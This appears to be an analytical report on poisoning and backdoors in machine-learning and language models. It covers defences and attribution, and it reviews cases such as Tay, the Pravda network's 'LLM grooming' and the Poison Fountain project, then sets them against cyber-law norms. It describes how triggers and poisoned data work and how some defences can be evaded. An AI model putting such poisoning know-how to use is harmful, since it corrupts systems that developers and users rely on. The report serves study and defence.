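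Developers can also combine checks. If a second filter had the same accuracy as the one described earlier but made independent mistakes, both filters would flag only about 1,000 clean documents in the billion, along with 245 of the 250 poisoned ones. One in five of the documents flagged by both would then be poisoned, and a person could read them all in a few days. But real filters tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Combining a content filter with a provenance check seems more promising than combining two content filters, because strange wording and a recent change of website ownership are largely unrelated.

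Some defences limit the damage without finding the poison. A developer can split the data into separate parts, train a classifier on each and let them vote on the label. Each poisoned photograph then affects only one classifier, so it can at most move one vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the lead is more than 1,000 votes, 500 poisoned photographs can't change the result. But the developer would need more than 1,000 classifiers, each trained on fewer than 100 of the 100,000 photographs, and they would probably be very inaccurate. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples if the model is to stay accurate.

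*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialised training method, targeted latent adversarial training, can also remove some backdoors even when nobody knows the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who expects this defence can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model unusable.

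The defenders' reply is good for a company that controls its own data and training, but much weaker for a customer who downloads a finished model or a developer who trains on a general crawl of the web. Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning. He adds that attackers can often cause damage with little effort, while defenders need a great deal to find and repair it.

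### Who did it

If the developer finds the backdoor and traces it to the 500 photographs, they can then try to identify the website the photographs came from, whoever bought its domain, and perhaps the employer or government behind the buyer. Each step needs different evidence, such as download logs, registration records and payments, and the investigation stops wherever a record is missing or false. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution as immature and costly. He lists states, criminals, business competitors, insiders and people with few resources as plausible attackers, and some poisoning methods are cheap enough for all of them.

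The effect may suggest a motive, since few people would gain from making a model classify tanks with a certain mark as civilian. But an attacker can easily plant a false clue, and a careless contractor could also have caused an error that affects only army lorries.

Watching who uses a backdoor doesn't settle the question either, since anyone who has seen the roof mark can paint a copy. Similarly, an observer who sees one triggered input for Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice backdoor can trigger others. Their signature backdoor is an exception because only someone with the secret key can make a new trigger, so two new triggers would at least point to people who shared the key.

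Attribution also gets harder with time. Hershkovitz warns that a manipulation may stay dormant until a crisis. By then the domain may have changed hands again, the labelling contractor may have deleted its logs, and the developer may have retrained the classifier several times.

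## How recorded cases fit the two schemes

Lists of real poisoning cases contain fewer real cases than they appear to. Two of the four that Hershkovitz presents as prominent and real are research studies. One is the 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION, in which Carlini and colleagues edited no live article and replaced images only in a local copy. The other is a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The two real cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. A flood of odd ransomware files and some recent protest projects also belong on the list, or at least arguably do.

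### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It imitated a 19-year-old American girl and was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within 16 hours it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist, and Microsoft suspended it. The company blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability.

It is fairly clear who attacked Tay and how. According to the AI Incident Database, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan and encouraged others to flood the bot with abuse. Participants needed only a Twitter account.

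How much Tay learned from its users is much less clear. Many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which made the bot echo whatever a user typed. A bot with frozen weights could have done the same. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of MITRE's case records, describes a stronger effect, in which users skewed Tay's dataset and the bot then repeated their language, unprompted, to innocent people. Some replies went beyond echoing. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism".

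But that reply doesn't show that Tay learned anything from the trolls. A program that stitches together phrases from a large body of older text could have produced the same muddle before the attack. Settling the question would require Tay's answers to the same questions from before the attack, or a copy of the bot that had never been through it. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe Tay as learning from its interactions with Twitter users, and Hershkovitz uses the case to show how quickly users can redirect a model. They may well be right, since Microsoft designed the bot to learn, but the published tweets aren't enough to tell whether Tay was learning or echoing.

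Tay fits easily into the route scheme as a system that learns from its users. Its place in the effect scheme depends on whether it learned the abuse. If it did, the attack was poisoning that made Tay misbehave in ordinary conversation, with no trigger. If Tay only repeated what users said, the attack wasn't poisoning.

### Ransomware that didn't run

VirusTotal is a service where anyone can upload a suspicious file, have it scanned by many antivirus products, and see their verdicts. Researchers and security companies also use the files and verdicts to train malware detectors.

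In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes their findings. Many samples had been uploaded to the same platform within a short time, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time. Someone had used a tool to create many mutated versions of one original file. Some of these couldn't run but were still labeled as ransomware.

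According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of the record that credits Christiaan Beek and his McAfee team, most of the mutant files wouldn't run, but several vendors still labelled them as ransomware, and they poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to identify the ransomware family. The files and labels are good evidence that the data was bad, but they don't show what a detector trained on it would get wrong. Showing that would require comparing a detector trained with the mutants to one trained without them.

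The motive is also unrecorded, and PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* appears to list the actor as unknown. The uploader may have wanted to cause false alarms, or to make the ransomware family harder to recognise so that real samples would evade detection. The uploader may also have only been checking whether antivirus products would recognise the mutants. In that case the poisoning was unintended, though the files are just as bad for training. AVID classes the case as "Ingest Poisoning" at the data-preparation stage. This label describes where the bad data entered, and little else is known.

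Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed that deliberate attacks of this kind are possible. They added small malicious patterns to harmless software so that antivirus products would label it harmful and spoil the training data of detectors that rely on those labels. This makes it more plausible that the 2020 case was poisoning, but it is not evidence about that uploader.

The security company Trend Micro has since added a case to MITRE's collection, describing it as based on a real-world data poisoning attack against a cloud-hosted model. If the attacker changed the model but not its training data, the case belongs under weight tampering.

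### Artists and saboteurs

Researchers at the University of Chicago built Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their images before posting them. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but a model trained on enough of these pictures without the artists' consent is supposed to draw something else when a user asks for a dog. This is targeted poisoning with correct captions, similar to the image attacks with correct-looking labels described earlier. If many artists altered pictures of many different subjects, the damage could become fairly general.

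The tool's makers demonstrated the effect on models they trained themselves. An artist who posts an altered picture can't repeat that test on a company's model, because the artist doesn't know whether a crawler collected the picture, whether it passed the developer's filters, or how many clean pictures of dogs the training set contained.

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, has a broader aim. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and declares, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." It asks website owners to hide links that lead AI crawlers to a supply of faulty computer code, according to Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* adds that the errors are subtle. An anonymous source told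 *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. If so, they have much better ways to poison training data than through strangers' websites, but the project as announced relies on the public web.

The intended effect here is indiscriminate, but there are reasons to doubt that it will be large. Halder and colleagues found that general damage shrinks as the poisoned share of the data falls, and the web contains a lot of working code that counteracts the poisoned code. Developers can also run code and discard what fails, though subtle errors might survive. Landymore leaves open how many website owners will join and whether AI companies can filter out the bad data.

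Both projects publish their intended effects online, so a developer can read them before training begins and still not know what the model will learn.

### Pravda and the chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. They seem to have very few readers, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

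The evidence for that intention is circumstantial but decent. Pravda has very few readers, and in January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in a talk that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the people who run Pravda were acting on it.

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (March 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, they identified the story as disinformation in another 48% of answers, and the remaining 18% were inconclusive.

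Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to back up a falsehood.

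The gap between 33% and 5% is probably due in large part to the different questions. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard and wrote the rest themselves, including three broad ones on subjects that reputable media had covered well. They complain that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. If the last complaint is right, 33% is too high. But they acknowledge that their own sample is small. Each chatbot answered each question eight times, and three of the four chatbots seldom changed their answers, so the 416 answers provide less information than 416 independent answers would.

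They attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have published very little. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as one about the number of Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. They argue that successful grooming would have shown up in answers to all kinds of questions.

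That argument is weaker than it looks, because targeted poisoning should also work best in a data void, as with the rarely mentioned medicines. A network that published on everything might succeed only in the voids, even without targeting them. According to Lawfare, both data voids and deliberate grooming are at work, and neither audit rules that out.

Neither explanation fits Gemini's results well. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims but never cited a Pravda site. It may have drawn on its training data or other websites, or made the answers up.

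### Text that a chatbot looks up

Neither audit shows that anyone poisoned a model's training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the results to the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, as in indirect prompt injection. A citation to a Pravda article therefore shows only that the chatbot's search found the article. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a list of sources with every answer, which probably encouraged the chatbots to search.

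Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Meduza quotes this NewsGuard sentence correctly in its article but calls the data "training data" in the headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Even with search switched off, a false answer wouldn't show that the model learned the claim from Pravda. The network copies its material from other outlets, so the model could have learned the same claim from the original. The cleanest test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included Pravda's pages, but outsiders can't run it because they can't train a frontier model twice.

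The same confusion surrounds a Reddit group from 2026. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement to feed AI systems bad information in protest. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), one such group on Reddit gained 46,000 followers in its first months. Its members posted a made-up story that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June. The AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the story as fact for a while but has since been corrected. The error almost certainly came from retrieval, because a search summary can pick up a new post without anyone retraining the model.

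Reddit has left the group alone because it considers the posts satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that these groups' activity is functionally similar to brands' attempts to influence AI answers about their products. An access record wouldn't distinguish the two, and their effects could look similar.

### Propaganda in a model's weights

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides more direct evidence about training data. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

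Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would still make up only 0.002% of a single release. The 250-document experiment that DFRLab cites as a reason for alarm tested a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. Graf and colleagues' product comparisons are a better guide to changing what a model asserts about Ukraine. In those comparisons, at a similar poisoning rate, fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect.

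DFRLab couldn't test how Pravda's pages affect a model because it used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It found that the model could complete a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word when given the opening. The article repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

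This is good evidence that the article's text was in the training data, perhaps through other sites that had copied it. It's weaker evidence of poisoning, because RT may have written the article only for human readers, and a model that can reproduce a text won't necessarily assert its claims when answering questions.

Common Crawl collected nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, during 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab reasonably concludes that archiving a page doesn't guarantee its use in training, though models don't memorise all their training data, so some of the pages may have been included anyway. Common Crawl archived many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, without their text, because the text loads only when a browser runs a script, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. The text of the network's paid press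 releases was archived, and Llama reproduced one of them almost verbatim.

### Filling in the two entries

For most of these cases, a developer could fill in the access entry but not the effect entry. None of the cases establishes that deliberately poisoned training data changed the behaviour of a major language model now in use. Tay is the best candidate for a learned effect in a deployed system, but the evidence for it is disputed.

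None of the recorded cases is known to have involved a break-in. People talked to a public bot, uploaded files to a service that accepts them, or published material on the web. The lack of a break-in doesn't settle whether publishing poisoned data breaches any norm.

Sorting by route puts Nightshade, Pravda and Poison Fountain in one class because all three rely on crawlers collecting public web pages. This grouping is useful to a developer building a filter, but it would be a poor basis for a government deciding how to respond, because it puts artists protecting their work in the same class as a state's propagandists.

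| Case | Who acted | Route | Intended effect | Effect shown | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users, some of them from 4chan | Conversations with the bot | Abusive tweets | Abusive tweets, partly by echoing | Good for the tweets, weak for learning |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | Uploads to a public service | Unknown | Antivirus products labelled broken files as ransomware | Good for the data, missing for any trained detector |
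| Nightshade | Artists | Altered images on the web | Wrong pictures of chosen subjects | Worked on its makers' own models | Laboratory tests only |
| Pravda network | Pro-Russian websites | Web pages open to crawlers and search engines | Probably to shape chatbots' answers | Some chatbots cited its pages | Good for presence in Common Crawl, disputed for answers, missing for training |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Anonymous, reportedly AI company staff | Links on volunteers' websites | Worse models overall | None | The project's own statements and an anonymous source |
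| Reddit group, 2026 | Reddit users | Public posts | False answers | One false search summary, since corrected | A news report, and almost certainly retrieval |

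## How cyber norms separate intelligence collection from interference

A government usually reacts very differently to a foreign intruder who reads data on its computers than to one who alters it. Covertly reading data is intelligence collection, which states complain about but widely tolerate. Interference includes altering data and disrupting or destroying data or systems.

In 2015, for example, the United States learned that somebody had copied the background-check records of more than 21 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. US officials suspected China. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, recalls that a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) still called this "honorable espionage work". He is unlikely to have said this if the intruders had altered the records.

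This tolerance is largely self-interested. Broeders and Kavanagh (2023) point out in *Shades of Grey* that states legally protect their own spies abroad while making foreign spying at home a crime, punishable by death in some countries. *Shades of Grey* distinguishes espionage from covert action, which includes sabotage, subversion and influence. The same agencies often do both, and experts disagree about whether covert action counts as intelligence work.

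The line between intelligence collection and interference appears in texts that differ widely in force. Binding law consists mainly of treaties and customary law, which forms when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Voluntary norms are agreed expectations that no court enforces. Policy is what a government tells its own officials to do, and the government can change it at any time. Osula and Rõigas (2016), in *International Cyber Norms*, complain that diplomats often blur binding law and voluntary norms, and that a 2013 UN report recommends "norms, rules and principles" without distinguishing them.

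### Collection and effects in US policy

The clearest wording of this distinction comes from Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), a secret policy that President Barack Obama signed in October 2012. The NSA refused to release it to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group (EPIC, 2013), but the text leaked in 2013.

The White House directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* defines a cyber effect as the "manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation, or destruction" of computers, networks, the infrastructure they control or the information on them. An operation that manipulates information therefore has a cyber effect even if every machine keeps running. Cyber collection is an operation whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence without being noticed. It involves entering a system without the owner's permission, so a break-in alone doesn't distinguish collection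 from an attack.

Collection and interference overlap in places. Collection includes any activity essential to it, such as hiding the intrusion, even if that activity has cyber effects. A spy who deletes log entries to hide an intrusion has altered data, but this still counts as collection. Collection also includes gathering information for future operations, some of which may be attacks.

An offensive operation, by contrast, is intended to "enable or produce" cyber effects. Under a literal reading, mapping a power company's network for a later attack could still be collection, but installing a tool that could shut the network down would be offensive, even if nothing has stopped working yet.

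The label determined which rules officials had to follow. The directive largely kept the existing procedures for collection. For offensive operations, officials had to respect international law on sovereignty and normally had to get consent from any country where they expected effects, though the president could make exceptions. Any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States, needed the president's approval, even if its purpose was collection.

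President Donald Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018. According to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, critics had complained that PPD-20's approval process delayed offensive operations. PPD-20 remains good evidence of how one very capable government separated spying from attack, but no other state could have held the United States to it.

### The Tallinn Manual on peacetime spying

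Nineteen experts in international law wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, according to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 clarifies cyber rules in peace, conflict short of war*. The manual gives their view of how existing law applies to cyber operations and is not legally binding. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia published it.

Rule 32 of the manual concerns espionage. As CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* explains, the experts concluded that peacetime cyber spying by states does not in itself violate international law, but the method might. Someone who crashes a hospital's computers while copying a patient's file may have broken the law by causing the crash. Most experts thought that calling such an operation espionage would not excuse it. A minority thought that espionage creates an exception for some acts that would otherwise be unlawful.

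Other lawyers disagree with the rule itself. Broeders and Kavanagh find three views in the literature. Some scholars consider espionage lawful, and some share the manual's position. Others consider espionage prohibited, either as a violation of sovereignty or, if it involves coercion, as unlawful intervention in another state's affairs.

The manual's view of methods can produce odd results. The experts consider it a violation of sovereignty for an agent to enter another country and use a USB stick to put malware on a computer there. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from a Berlin think-tank, gives the example of malware that only copies the medical records of the country's leader. The victim could rightly call this unlawful but might reasonably treat it as ordinary spying that doesn't require a firm response, so states may tolerate operations that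 the law doesn't permit.

States have also tried to restrict one kind of spying because of its purpose. In 2015 the G20 countries declared that no state should steal trade secrets to give its own companies a competitive advantage, and the United States and China made a similar commitment to each other. These are political promises, and according to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that customary law contains no such ban.

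### Three separate crimes

Criminal law doesn't tolerate either reading or altering other people's data without permission, but it treats them as separate offences. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, obliges its parties to punish several acts, including these:

- Illegal access: entering all or part of a computer system without right.
- Data interference: damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data without right.
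- System interference: seriously hindering the functioning of a computer system, without right, by inputting, altering or deleting data, or in similar ways.

Someone who breaks into a clinic's computer and reads a file commits the first offence. If they also change the blood type in the file, they commit the second, even if the computer still works perfectly. The third requires a serious disruption, such as flooding the clinic's system with messages until nobody can use it. An earlier Council of Europe recommendation called this third offence "computer sabotage".

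The convention's explanatory report treats planting a virus or a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a harmless one) as a form of data interference. Criminal law can therefore apply to a hidden function once someone installs it, even before it does anything.

Countries can narrow these offences. They may require that data interference cause serious harm, and they decide for themselves when disruption of a system is serious. Some governments opposed punishing mere intrusion because it may do no damage, or may even reveal a weakness that the owner can fix. The convention therefore lets a country limit the offence of illegal access to cases where, for example, the intruder overcame security measures or meant to obtain data. Using a system open freely to the public is not illegal access.

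The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). It legally requires them to make these acts crimes in their own legal systems, but it doesn't settle whether one state wrongs another by spying on it. The explanatory report accepts the interception of private communications as rightful if the authorities lawfully authorise it for national security. A foreign intelligence officer can still face charges in the country whose computers they entered, as Chinese army officers did in the United States in 2014.

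The UN Convention against Cybercrime repeats the three offences in almost the same words (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025). It is not yet in force and will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). The Dutch government's treaty database lists 81 signatories, including the EU but not the United States, and only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*).

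Azerbaijan has already used the option to punish data interference only if it causes serious harm. A harmless change to someone's records could therefore be a crime in Vietnam but not in Azerbaijan. Signatories are also still arguing about how the convention will work. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules of procedure for the body that will oversee it, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

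### Three positions on sovereignty

When a foreign intelligence service remotely copies files from a ministry's server and leaves everything working, what the victim state may do in return depends partly on whether the intrusion violated its sovereignty. If the intrusion was unlawful, the state may be able to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law permits in response to a wrong. If it was merely unfriendly, the state is mostly limited to steps that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions.

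Kurosaki divides states into three camps, depending on how they balance protection against foreign intrusions with freedom to carry out their own.

France and the African Union lead the first camp, which uses an access-based threshold, under which any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is a violation, whatever its effect. An operation to copy the ministry's files would therefore be unlawful from the moment of entry. The African Union (2024) states explicitly that no minimum harm is necessary. It argues that states differ so much in technical ability that a harm threshold would mainly benefit the most powerful ones, and warns that this could lead to serious abuses. Kurosaki adds that the Union's 55 member states have overwhelmingly been targets of such operations, so a strict rule restricts them little.

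Austria took a similar position in 2024, after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry, and also applied it to industrial spying. France belongs less clearly to this group. Broeders and Kavanagh quote a 2019 French statement that cyber espionage is not illegal under international law but may become so when linked with a wrongful act. France could reconcile this with an access-based threshold by treating the break-in as the wrongful act, but then very little hacking for intelligence would be lawful.

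The second camp includes the *Tallinn Manual*, Japan and most Western states. This camp uses an effects-based threshold, under which a remote operation violates sovereignty only if it causes physical damage, loss of function or interference with inherently governmental functions, such as running elections or collecting taxes. Quietly copying the ministry's files would normally fall below that threshold. The manual's experts did not agree on how much function a system has to lose.

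Kurosaki describes this as a compromise. It gives states some protection against foreign operations while leaving them room for their own. Japan, for example, has authorised its officials to enter computers remotely and neutralise them as part of its cyber defence. A strict ban on unauthorised access would make that much harder to justify when the computers are abroad.

The United Kingdom and the United States make up the third camp, which keeps the most freedom to operate. The United Kingdom doesn't accept that international law yet contains a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace. It relies instead on the ban on intervention, which covers only coercion in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. Altering an election result might well count as coercion, but copying the ministry's files doesn't.

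The United States has been less definite. In 2021 it said that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but it did not commit to treating sovereignty as an independent rule. It also maintains, in a passage quoted by CCDCOE, that remote operations on computers in another country are not unlawful in themselves, especially if they have little or no effect. One reason it gives is that the internet's design may lead to some encroachment on other countries' territory.

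Kurosaki attributes both positions to self-interest. British and American agencies carry out many quiet intrusions abroad, and a rule against unauthorised access would make those unlawful. This is plausible, but Kurosaki is inferring the governments' motives, and neither government gives this as its legal reason.

He also thinks that customary law is moving towards the access-based threshold. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that the African Union's statement makes a requirement of harm very difficult to defend. States keep breaking into one another's networks, including China and Russia, which both strongly defend sovereignty. Kurosaki argues that these intrusions don't undermine the rule, because a state that breaks a rule and denies having done so doesn't weaken it. He takes this principle from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United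 States*.

That reply protects an existing rule, but it is weaker evidence that a new one has formed. Broeders and Kavanagh note that secrecy makes it hard to establish what states do or what they believe the law requires. Governments that publicly blame another state for an operation rarely say which rule it broke. For now, one government could treat the copying of files as a violation while another treats the same act as ordinary spying.

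### Hidden functions, tampering and financial data

Some cyber norms cover products that someone has altered before they reach the user. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states agreed on norms that, as Osula and Rõigas explain, are expressly voluntary and don't prohibit anything international law allows. Under one of them, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that people can trust the security of digital products, and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of "harmful hidden functions".

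The norm doesn't define "harmful", so it was unclear whether a hidden function that only copies data would count. 2021 guidance from a later UN group suggests that it would, because it refers to hidden functions that may compromise confidentiality as well as integrity and availability. If so, the norm covers hidden functions used for spying as well as those used for interference, although the two are usually treated differently. But most of the norm concerns precautions states should take, with much less on what their own intelligence agencies must not do.

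In 2018, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of former officials and other experts, proposed a more direct norm, under which neither states nor anyone else should tamper with products and services during development or production, or allow others to do so, if this may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. In its explanation, the commission objects to tampering with a whole product line that many people rely on, but leaves room for a state to intercept and alter a small number of devices to spy on particular targets.

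The SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, shows why scale might matter. Intruders hid code in an update to widely used network software. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the intruders then spied on a much smaller number of them. US and British authorities attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied it. The purpose seems to have been collection, and PPD-20's definitions would probably have classified the operation on that basis. Under the commission's norm, altering a product used by thousands of organisations could be objectionable even if the intruders only wanted to read those organisations' email.

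In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think-tank, proposed a norm that follows the line between reading and altering more closely. States would promise not to manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms, or knowingly support anyone who did. The proposal doesn't cover spying on banks, so a state could secretly read a list of account balances but not change it. The financial system depends on people trusting such records, so a few false balances could do damage far beyond one bank. States share an interest in avoiding this, but many also want to keep tracking the money of terrorists and rivals.

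Governments formally support the UN norms, while the other two are proposals by private bodies. Even an agreed norm can be hard to apply. Under another of the 2015 norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, but Interface points out that states have no common definition of the term. German law counts only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, so a very literal reader might conclude that the norm does not protect the smaller ones.

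| Text | Status | Reading data | Altering data or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 | US policy, rescinded in 2018 | Collection, mostly under existing procedures | Stricter rules, unless essential to collection |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | Experts' view of binding law | Not unlawful in itself | Violates sovereignty if the effects are serious enough |
| Budapest Convention | Binding treaty | Illegal access, if it involves a break-in | Data interference or system interference |
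| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Treaty not yet in force | The same offence | The same offences |
| African Union position | Its members' view of binding law | Unlawful if a state enters without permission | Unlawful for the same reason |
| UN supply-chain norm | Voluntary norm | Hidden functions that spy are probably included | Hidden functions that do damage are included |
| Global Commission norm | Private proposal | Targeted tampering in order to spy is acceptable | No tampering that threatens wider stability |
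| Carnegie proposal | Private proposal | Not covered | No manipulation of financial data |

### One intrusion, two uses

The distinction between collection and interference is hardest to apply to an intruder who hasn't yet done any damage. To attack a network at short notice, a state usually has to break in well beforehand, learn how the network works and keep a way back in, and spies do much the same things.

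The central problem of Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* is that spying on a network is hard to distinguish from preparing to attack it. A state may enter a rival's network only to find out whether the rival is planning an attack, but a rival that discovers the intrusion has good reason to fear the worst. Spying that one side considers defensive can therefore lead the other to prepare for conflict.

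Pre-positioning means gaining access to a system, or hiding a function in it, in order to cause harm later. The best-known example involves Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. In February 2024 US agencies reported that it had broken into the networks of US critical infrastructure organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying and that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China has denied responsibility.

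Interface goes further and concludes that such intrusions into energy and water systems can only be meant for disruption. That is a little too strong, since a military planner might also want to know which bases depend on which power station. But a water company holds few secrets worth years of effort, so the agencies' conclusion is reasonable. They inferred it from the group's targets and behaviour, because the group is not known to have shut anything down.

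A state with an access-based threshold could call these intrusions unlawful as soon as it discovered them. Under an effects-based threshold, the legal case is much weaker until something stops working. Under the British approach, the victim would have to show coercion, which is difficult if the intruder stayed hidden and made no demands. Kurosaki notes that the United States has responded to Volt Typhoon with measures available under its own law, which it can use without deciding whether the intrusions violate international law.

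Interface lists "red flags" to help governments judge such cases. These are signs that an operation is irresponsible and deserves a firm response. The list is policy advice, based partly on interviews and a survey of practitioners. Interface concedes that it is often impossible to tell whether an intruder intends disruption, partly because an operator can switch from copying data to destroying it mid-operation, so it recommends looking at the target and the tools. Malware built for industrial equipment, or with a function for wiping data, suggests that its owner intends more than spying. In one of Interface's examples, someone alters the software updates of fighter jets so that the jets' systems fail when they cross a certain latitude.

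An intruder's tools don't always expose it. Volt Typhoon relied heavily on stolen passwords and administrative programs already on its victims' computers, so investigators often had no malware to examine.

States other than China also practice pre-positioning. Interface also lists malware placed in parts of the Russian power grid, ready to disrupt it in response to election interference. US newspapers have attributed such an operation to the US government. A state that prepares attacks in this way has a reason not to support a rule that would make the preparation unlawful.

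## Whether the line can be applied to poisoning

Under PPD-20's definitions, poisoning another country's training data would have been interference, because it manipulates information. Not all lawyers who have since written about poisoning accept that its legality should depend on the distinction between copying data and interfering with it. Some think international law leaves states almost as free to sabotage training data as to copy it. Kurosaki also treats copying and poisoning alike, but thinks both should be unlawful if done without permission to enter the system.

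### Sabotage under the same rule as spying

Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They call this cyber sabotage and conclude that carefully designed operations could be lawful, though they say they do not advocate them.

Corn and Jensen explain their reasoning in *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a summary on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog run from the US military academy at West Point. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and they think poisoning is unlikely to count as force. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, a use of force, but no state has said so.

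That leaves the ban on intervention, which covers only coercive acts. Corn and Jensen argue that whether poisoning is coercive depends mainly on the outcome the culprit intended. Neither the kind of data nor the act of corrupting it settles the question. An agency that corrupts the vehicle classifier's photographs may be coercing a rival if it wants to dictate the rival's policy or take away a choice that belongs to the rival alone, but it may not be if it only wants to slow the rival's research. They admit that there is very little state practice to go on, and add that the answer could also depend on where the data came from and how valuable it is at that stage of development.

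They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage or espionage unlawful in itself. If they are right, the line between collection and interference matters much less in law than in diplomacy.

Their argument depends on poisoning being lawful in itself, because they rule out the usual justifications for an unlawful act. China's AI research is not an armed attack, so the United States couldn't claim self-defence. In most cases the research isn't an unlawful intervention either, so the United States couldn't justify poisoning as a countermeasure.

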